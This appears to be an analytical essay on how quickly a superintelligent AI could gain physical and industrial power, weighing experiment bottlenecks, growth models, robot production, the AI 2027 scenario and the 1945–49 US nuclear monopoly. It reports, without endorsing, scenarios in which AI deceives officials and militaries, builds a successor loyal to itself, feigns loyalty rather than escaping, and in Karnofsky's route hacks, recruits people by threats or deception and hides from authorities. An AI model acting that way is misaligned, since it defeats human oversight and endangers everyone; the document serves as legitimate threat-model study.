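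Chemists therefore use approximations, and the computing time for the more accurate ones rises quickly as the number of electrons grows. Suppose a less accurate method takes one minute for 100 electrons and its time grows with the cube of their number, while a more accurate method takes 100 minutes for the same 100 electrons and its time grows with the fourth power.

| Electrons | Rough method | Better method |
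|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A molecular machine with moving parts would have many thousands of electrons. Machine learning can speed up some calculations of how those electrons behave, but a system trained on approximate results usually reproduces their errors. For this reason, titotal rejects the idea that better theory could make experiments unnecessary.

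The weakness of this argument is that engineers rarely need exact answers. They can choose designs that are easy to predict and leave a wide margin for error. Learned shortcuts can also work without solving the equation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured. The difficulty of exact calculation therefore rules out one way of avoiding experiments, but we can't infer from it how many experiments a clever designer would need.

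### How far thinking has replaced testing

According to *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, even very fast thinkers sometimes have to wait for results, but they can shorten the wait. Old data may already contain the answer. If not, a good researcher can look for a quicker test, run many rough tests side by side, or combine several in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it is easier to build something that works whichever theory is right. For example, the first GPS satellites could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction.

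Yudkowsky and Soares also give historical examples, which are less impressive than they sound. The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, so better methods did make the work much faster, but only after a decade. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before the 1919 eclipse confirmed the theory, so careful thinkers didn't need to wait for that confirmation. But astronomers had measured that orbit very precisely for decades, and a planet circling the Sun is a far simpler system than a cell.

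AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, is better evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that experiments would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work, or about 1,500 hours per protein, to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. The 80 years looks far too low, since the public archive of measured structures held only a few hundred thousand after half a century. But the hours overstate the saving, because nobody would have tried to measure most of those structures.

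AlphaFold also removed the need for only one kind of experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while laboratory methods can reveal more about the smaller molecules attached to the protein, which matter for drugs. Researchers still have to test whether a drug works in patients.

The evidence from materials is similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a model by Zeni and colleagues that proposes new inorganic materials with chosen properties. Its developers made one of these materials, and the chosen property was within 20% of the target. The model did much of the searching, but the developers had to make the material to find out how close it was.

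In both fields, AI has made good candidates much easier to generate. If each candidate still takes as long to test, the gain comes from testing fewer bad ones, and that gain is largest where tests are slow and most candidates used to fail.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Some of those tests are very slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He borrows a question from economics, asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply, and lists five limits.

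| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Replace animal experiments with tests on cells |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator | Build the accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable | Very little |
| Constraints from people | Rules on clinical trials | Improve the trial system |
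| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and trials on people often take years. Many experiments also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, but less as AI finds ways around them.

Even so, he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that he thinks a few major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that more talent could make them come at least ten times as fast. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or changing living things. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is his best example. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they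 could use it to edit genes.

CRISPR suggests that good ideas can go unnoticed for decades. But we know about it because it worked, and nobody has counted the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. Discovering tools faster also doesn't shorten the clinical trials that follow, so patients might benefit much later than biologists do.

Amodei thinks making AI still smarter would help less and less, because other factors would limit progress by then. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

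The objection matters because thinking speed explains little of the gap between Amodei and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. But if a tenth of a project's time is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, then by Amdahl's law, going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2-fold to tenfold. Yudkowsky's timescale therefore requires the waiting itself to almost disappear, while Amodei expects it to shrink over years.

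### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to quantify the same question for all of technology. If the last hundred years of progress had happened in ten, the Moon landing would have come less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. They think AI will probably speed up progress this much once it matches human researchers.

They use essentially the same equation as Forethought's model of software, but for technology in general:

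growth rate of technology = c × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort and A is now the level of technology. In the past, research effort grew by about 4% a year, which was enough for technology to improve by 1.25% a year.

To go ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. After that, it has to grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is

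21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it reaches human level, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. If research required only thinking, this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs equipment and physical work, so they repeat the calculation with thinking as 70% of the research input, roughly labor's share of research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten million.

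Their formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. With a lower elasticity, the formula that Whitfill and Wu used for AI research gives a ceiling here too:

| Elasticity | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research effort | Growth in laboratories needed to reach 620 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | None |
| 0.83 | 410 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 11 times | 56 times |

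An expansion of 50% in ten years would be easy. A 56-fold expansion takes almost six doublings, or about six years at Binder's pace, and that growth can't start until robots can build and run laboratories. If the technology explosion needs a 56-fold expansion, it would have to wait for the industrial explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a model, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers spend more and more of their time waiting for experiments. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes technology grow by about 20% a year. Their target in this version is 15%, so the result is just above it, but the calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this model.

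They give other reasons for optimism. With so much AI thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the best experiments and analysing the results. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories. And a century of progress is an average over all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for no progress in medicine.

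The last point makes their conclusion more likely but less relevant to physical power. By that measure, the world could make a century of progress in a decade while its factories hardly changed. A country with new mathematics and the same steel mills would have an advantage in some areas, such as breaking codes, but could not build things any faster.

### Fruit flies, rats and robots

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's work on the industrial explosion, look to nature for the maximum speed at which machines could copy themselves if the technology does arrive. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are so simple that they might never be able to build complicated machines. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at animals with brains, which can adjust their behavior to what they sense. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days. Fruit flies are weak and not very clever,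 so rats are a more cautious comparison. A rat population can double in about six weeks, or grow about 400-fold in a year.

These figures prove that physical things can sense, move and reproduce that fast, but not that an industrial economy could. Flies and rats eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, whereas robots would have to start from ore, sand and sunlight. A fly also only has to make more flies, while an economy of robots would have to make furnaces, chips and power plants as well as more robots.

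Animals don't set a true maximum either. Evolution never selected for a fast-growing industrial system, and machines can do many things that no animal can.

Davidson and Hadshar check their answer by extending the trend in manufacturing costs. If robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each used as much power as a human body, there could be about 10^14 of them, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. If doubling times fell tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production, they would drop from a year to about nine hours. With the most favorable cost trend on record for an ordinary industry, they would drop to less than a second. No factory could build another factory in a second, so the trend must stop holding at some point, but we can't find that point from this calculation.

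Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the fruit fly a nice existence proof but weak evidence on its own, since someone else can always pick a different animal. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. The only public example it identifies is another piece of work by Binder, on a simple solar power system that abundant robot labor could build. Binder found that the system could double within weeks, close to the pace of rats and much faster than the roughly 18 months the solar-powered economy takes in the industrial model.

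That is better evidence than an animal, because it starts from parts that engineers understand, but it covers only the power supply. A similar estimate for molecular machines would have to include how many reactions someone must test before the first assembler works and how long each test takes.

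## AI 2027's route from data centers to factories

A superintelligence that couldn't build molecular machines would have to start with the factories people already have. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes how it might get them. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from its first useful coding assistants to a world run by robots. In one of its two endings, "race", AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, "slowdown", a small committee of people stays in charge.

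Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AI to match and then overtake people, though their median dates were later, between 2028 and 2035. They warned that the events of 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster than in the story.

### Research speeds up fiftyfold

Almost everything in the scenario follows from how much AI speeds up AI research.

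| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI workforce | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding assistants | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | A team of AI agents for every researcher | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best coders at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies | 10 times |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human researchers | 25 times |
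| September 2027 | 300,000 copies, thinking about 50 times as fast as people | 50 times |

The last column covers algorithms only. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A tenfold speed-up in algorithms therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. Likewise, the figure for January 2027 implies that overall progress is twice as fast, close to what METR estimated for Anthropic in late 2026.

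The later figures are more aggressive. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess was only a 20-fold speed-up for an automated company with two-thirds as many AI researchers as OpenBrain has in September, thinking at the same speed. Each of OpenBrain's copies is better at AI research than any person, but a 50-fold speed-up is still a lot to expect when experiments have to share the same chips.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculate the scenario's dates by guessing how long people alone would need for each step, without extra computing power for training, and then adjusting for the help AI provides. Starting with an AI that outperforms the best human coders, they guess that people would need four years to build one that matches the best researchers in every part of AI research, 19 more to build one that far surpasses those researchers, and 95 more to build one that far surpasses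 people at everything. The scenario fits these 118 years of work into the nine months from March to December 2027, so progress averages almost 160 times the pace of people working alone.

The 95-year estimate for the last step is mostly guesswork, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, and the 80% interval extends from June 2027 to beyond 2100. For March 2027 itself, however, the scenario has a smaller speed-up than the forecast, fourfold instead of fivefold.

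### AI advises the government before it has robots

China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and its leading company, DeepCent, stays a few months behind from then on. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind.

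The AI then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. In December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Similarly, in the slowdown ending, the president asks a different and apparently loyal AI for advice on geopolitics in February 2028.

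In AI 2027's race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control of their future, and the robot economy doesn't exist yet. AI gains its power by giving advice, which requires no new factories. Robots later allow it to operate without people.

### A million robots a month

In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the government waives most of the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes weapons and consumer goods, but most of it goes into building more capacity.

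The pace differs between the endings. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, both countries announce the zones in February 2028. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Its planners expect to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028. In the race ending, the zones don't reach that rate until the end of 2028.

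The slowdown ending's figure of a million robots includes vehicles and specialised assembly-line machines, so it is smaller than it sounds. A human-sized robot also contains far less material than a car. But it needs many precise motors and gears that car factories don't make, so the suppliers of those parts would have to expand as quickly as robot production.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the build-up with the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligences could make that kind of switch about five times as fast. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took roughly three years from groundbreaking in 1941 to peak production in 1944. A fifth of that is about seven months, which fits the race ending but is too slow for the mid-2028 target in the slowdown ending. But Ford had to build a new plant, and converting an existing one could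 be quicker.

As evidence that good management can save this much time, AI 2027 cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the normal time. It takes the remark "with a massive grain of salt", which is right because installing chips that somebody else has made is much easier than starting to mass-produce a new machine.

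AI 2027 calculates that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons. This is weak evidence about how fast factories can build more factories, because the steel and most of the parts come from other companies, and a car plant can't turn cars into another car plant.

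If the zones had to supply themselves, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that their economy would double in about a year. Trade with the human economy makes it faster. They describe growth speeding up by about one and a half factors of ten from today's doubling time of 20 years, which gives

20 / 10^1.5 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

At that pace, the zones would have made 20 million robots by about the end of 2029, two years after superintelligence. Binder's input-output model reaches that number about four years after full automation.

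The last stage of the race ending needs far faster growth than this. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. With a doubling time of seven and a half months, the zones would have made only about 35 million robots by then, fewer than one for every 200 people. Covering the ocean would require doubling times of weeks or less. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider that possible, by analogy with insects and algae, but they don't work out how industry would reach that speed.

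### Why people hand over factories and weapons

People in AI 2027 could refuse at every stage. OpenBrain's committee could stop using the AI under suspicion, local governments could enforce their rules, and generals could keep people in charge of weapons. In the scenario, they all give way because they fear a rival might not hold back.

In AI 2027's scenario, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2028, the American AI Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons and promises a defence within months. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The generals are uncomfortable about taking people out of the loop but agree.

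Competition alone could produce the same build-up, even without deception by the AI. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI honestly sets out the president's options, including a deal with China, but he chooses to race, and both countries start building robots. The factories keep growing even after the two AIs agree on a treaty five months later. An obedient AI would, however, leave people in control of the result.

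Competition could also wreck the build-up. Industrial zones on this scale would be easy to see from space, so a government that expected to lose would have time to attack first. In the scenario, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centers, and Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. A war over Taiwan would cut off much of the computing power that the robot economy needs. The route therefore depends on fear driving governments to give up their safeguards without driving them to war.

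### Karnofsky's route without robots

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could take power even if nobody gave it a factory. It wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many copies. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, that power could run

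10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 320 million years of work

Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI, the equivalent of 20 million researchers, is much lower but still more people than any army has.

In Karnofsky's argument, AI copies get money and computing power by working, trading or hacking. They recruit people through payment, threats, deception or a sincere promise of good treatment later. These human allies can rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities may not realise that an AI is using the property. Lacking a body is then only an inconvenience, since people already run companies by email with some employees they have never met.

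Most of the difficulties are in staying hidden. The copies start on chips that a company owns and can switch off. Large purchases of chips and electricity leave records, and any human ally could inform on them. The copies would also have to share an aim and keep to it. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into an outside company's systems in 2026. That makes hacking by the copies more credible, but running a secret organisation for years would be much harder.

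*AI 2027* argues in a footnote that an AI that escapes will probably get caught eventually, whereas one that seems loyal gets more computing power, more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they could be wrong. An AI might escape because it can't make its successor share its goals, or because it expects a company in a hurry to punish it only lightly. Defense officials in the scenario worry that an escaped AI might ally with a foreign government. Their precedent is Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and came back to destroy it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies.

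Karnofsky's route and AI 2027's race ending both need human helpers. In the race ending the helpers are the authorities themselves, while in Karnofsky's route they have to deceive the authorities. His route is therefore harder to sustain, but it could happen even if every government behaved sensibly.

Either route would get easier as governments automated their own work. A ruler normally needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. Chan and colleagues point out that if important state functions were automated, someone could seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

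### Slow organisations and borrowed power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the same month as *AI 2027*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against fast routes like these. They distinguish new AI methods from useful products, and both from adoption. Adoption goes only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform manufacturing because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and production lines to get the full benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

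Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI's ability does not in itself give it power. People can reshape the world because they have tools and institutions, and a clever AI without access to either can do little. The organisations that use AI can limit its permissions, monitor it and require human approval for important actions. They doubt that competition will force organisations to drop these controls. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for instance, have generally done worse than safer ones.

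Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals don't wait for their organisations to adopt AI. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots at work within a couple of years of their release. That is a good reason to expect fast adoption of AI for advice, but a weaker one for machinery, since an employee can't install a robot production line on their own initiative.

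The scenario itself suggests a stronger reply, that very few organisations have to adopt AI quickly. New medicines still move through the American regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed in 2028. Most companies could be slow too, because the route needs only one AI company, a few hundred senior officials, the armed forces and the special zones. The owners of old factories had to rebuild them for electricity, but new factories in the zones could be designed for AI from the start.

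Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that AI has to get its power from people. Agent-5 wins it through ordinary lobbying and useful advice, and *AI 2027* says the story would still work if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is believable that this would get an AI access to officials, since lobbyists get that all the time, but less believable that it would get an AI control of weapons, which no lobbyist has ever had.

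Neither side has shown how fast armies would adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, although pressure from rivals would be strongest there. In AI 2027, bureaucracy and slow purchasing limit the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026, yet about a year and a half later the Pentagon hands control of its weapons to AI. Armies have sometimes changed that quickly during wars, but in the scenario there is only the fear of war.

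In a joint article in late 2025, members of the two teams agreed that AI will probably behave like other technologies until it can do nearly everything people can, and that the world would not stay normal if such an AI arrived and came into wide use soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether that AI is coming soon.

### How long AI would need human workers

An AI that attacked people too early would lose its electricity. *AI 2027* gives this kind of weakness as the reason Agent-5 waits. People still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and might stop it permanently, while it loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. Agent-5 has effective control of OpenBrain and the government by early 2028, but the attack comes only in mid-2030, from a successor that the American and Chinese AIs design together.

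Data centers would stop within hours or days without power, depending on their backup fuel, but would decline much more slowly without new chips. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years. An AI could therefore do without chip factories for a long time if it had a reliable power supply, such as solar panels and batteries, which need no fuel and little labor. But it would be losing chips while its human opponents could make more.

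Replacing the whole industrial workforce would take longer. Manufacturing, mining and utilities employ about 14 million people in the United States. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, just under 5 million robots could replace them. At the pace in *AI 2027*, the zones would have made that many by about the middle of 2029. In Binder's model, making that many would probably take two or three years from full automation.

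Those estimates are optimistic because they ignore imports and assume that robots can do every job. The robot economy in *AI 2027* depends at first on human-run mines and shipments from the human economy. Advanced chips are probably the hardest thing to replace, because the factories in Taiwan need machines and chemicals from several other countries. Even with plenty of robots, an AI might need years to copy that supply chain.

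An AI could also hold power without being self-sufficient, as kings did without growing their own food. People might go on running the power plants because the AI paid them well, or because they didn't know they were working for it. To take advantage of the AI's dependence on them, they would have to recognise the danger and act together. In the scenario, American officials agree in August 2027 on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. A year later, using it would mean switching off their own military planning and much of the economy while China's AI kept running.

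### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland began pushing their dates back soon after publication. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records a modest change in May 2025, and a second change in July pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, made a larger revision in December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. With median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI along the way, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power in experiments added another, and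 changes to other estimates accounted for the rest.

The new model also has a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. More computing power and better coding can still speed up progress. AI Futures Project gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

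AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the delay. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human coding staff, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, and another update later in 2026 brought the dates slightly closer. The December revision had come more from changes to the model than from new evidence, so these dates depend heavily on how the forecasters model research.

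The revisions contain much less about factories. The December model leaves out automated chip production and the wider economy. Lifland used his own judgement to account for these, and they were one of the main reasons he raised his chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later and with a smaller lead for any one company. A smaller lead would put more pressure on each government to hand over its factories.

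AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), they do this through a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo's team expects very fast industrial growth even without superintelligence or an arms race.

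## The American nuclear monopoly and whether a technological lead becomes dominance

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology or anything else, that is large enough for complete world domination. The United States did not gain one from its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

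### Thirteen bombs and 22 bombers

The United States had few bombs at first. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists only 13 for 1947. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but each falls between the official figure for the same year and the official figure for the next, so the two sets may come from different times of year.

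| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Total explosive power, official, in kilotons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

From 1947 to 1949, the official count of American bombs doubled about every six and a half months, nearly twice as fast as Binder expects an automated economy to grow. But the stockpile started so small that the United States had at most a few dozen bombs for half of its monopoly.

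In 1947 the United States had little capacity to deliver an atomic attack. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that the Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for such attacks, had 22 aircraft able to carry the bomb that year. It held no bombs, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled the weapons and their assembly. In April 1947 the Commission probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

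Broiler, a war plan from late 1947, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow, and repeating the attack if necessary. The planners didn't know how many bombs existed and assumed at least 100, but in June 1948 there were barely fifty. The B-29 bomber also lacked the range to return from some targets, so crews would have had to fly one-way missions to them.

Many crews might not have found their targets. The Air Force had listed about 4,000 industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but its information was often out of date. Much of it came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there, and the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949.

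According to Battle, 175 Soviet divisions and 75 from Eastern Europe faced fewer than 20 Western ones, so the United States could have lost its allies in Western Europe if it had launched an atomic attack. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated in May 1949 that even a successful atomic offensive would destroy only 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity and would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet Union had recovered from worse in 1941 and 1942, when Germany overran much of its territory and industry.

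### Lack of means and lack of will

American leaders tried to use their monopoly to win concessions. At a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly warned his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket". The meeting ended without agreement.

In June 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the world's atomic resources, including the American bombs. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The talks stalled, largely over inspections and penalties. The United States failed to get an agreement that nobody else would build a bomb, even though this was much less than domination.

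Some people wanted to use or threaten force to stop other countries from developing atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favored threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann supported a preventive attack.

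NSC-68, a policy paper that reached President Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war because an atomic attack probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then, but both reasons had also applied when only the United States had the bomb.

Until 1948, lack of means is enough to explain why the United States didn't dominate the Soviet Union. In 1949, when it had 170 bombs, lack of will probably mattered more, though the Harmon estimate suggests that the means were still inadequate. Means and will are hard to separate because the shortage of means was partly a choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion, and Truman held them to about half of that, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke a war. A government that wanted to dominate would have built more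 bombers and trained more crews.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. A comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a bet with even odds of world supremacy or destruction. The United States would probably have declined the bet, but an AI that didn't mind risk might accept it.

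The nuclear monopoly was also a narrower advantage than the one people fear from AI. The United States had a single new weapon and was short of aircraft and intelligence, while a superintelligence might improve all three together. But an AI leader's main rivals today could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do before 1949.

### Bostrom's single winner and Hanson's many competitors

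Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. In past technology races, the leading project has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If a takeoff lasts weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will be going through it at the same time.

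Even a rival that starts before the leader finishes can fall far behind. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader in Chan and colleagues' example of accelerating software progress. At first, the leader's software is about 1.6 times better than the rival's. After 17 months, the leader's software has improved 512-fold and the rival's about 35-fold, so the leader's is almost 15 times better.

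But the rival is still only three months behind. If the leader's progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level three months later, so the leader has to turn its advantage into something lasting before then. A slower takeoff gives the leader more time but a smaller advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that one project could still come to dominate.

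The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 and has kept his position since. Hanson thinks of intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which depends on its own set of methods. Innovators all over the world improve those methods and usually sell the results, which pays for their next project and lets others build on the work. To take over, he argues, one small project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, while cutting itself off from their customers and ideas.

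Hanson compares AI with farming and industry. Both made the world economy grow far faster, but the places that had them first gained only a moderate advantage because others copied them. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though a person in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging one all-powerful machine.

Yudkowsky replied that AI projects of the time exchanged very little of their work and behaved more like separate species than like firms in one economy. An AI that could rewrite itself would have even less need to trade.

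Developments since then have supported each of them on a different point. One large model can now do a wide variety of tasks, so a single advance in training can improve many abilities at once, which Hanson thought unlikely. But several companies have built such models using similar methods, much as Hanson would have expected. We can't tell from either development what will happen after AI takes over the research.

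Christiano made Hanson's objection more precise in a contribution to Grace's guide. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, because the world is so much bigger. AI companies have since grown much larger, and one that spends $100 billion a year would reach the same scale with a hundredfold jump. One reader objected that a project might only need to outmatch the world's armies, not outproduce the whole economy.

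### Gaps between companies, countries and open models

Recent leads in AI have been shorter than the American nuclear monopoly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The American company OpenAI had first shown o1, its closed reasoning model, about four months earlier.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1 alone had made this easier, because it included a graph of how the model's results improved when it used more computing power to answer.

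The gaps could widen if some companies automate research sooner than others. In 2026, growth in Anthropic's index of model ability sped up, while Google DeepMind's index rose at a steady rate. But the companies use different indexes, so we can't use these results to measure the gap between them. Chan and colleagues also point out that companies use new systems internally before releasing them. A comparison of released models could therefore miss most of a leader's advantage.

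### The value of a two-year head start

If two equal economies grow at the same steady rate and one starts earlier, its advantage is

ratio of output = 2^(head start / doubling time)

With Binder's doubling time of about a year, a two-year head start gives a fourfold advantage. If growth is faster, the same head start gives a far larger one.

| Doubling time | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
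|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

Producing four times as much would matter a great deal in a long war. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, without needing workers to make them. A small country with automated industry could then have more firepower than a much larger one without it.

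The factor of four applies only once the expansion is well under way. In Binder's model of the early years, electricity output takes about four years to double and two more to double again. In year six, the leader has four times its original output and a country that started two years later has twice its original output, so the head start gives the leader a twofold advantage. The gap in robots would be larger, because their number grows faster at first.

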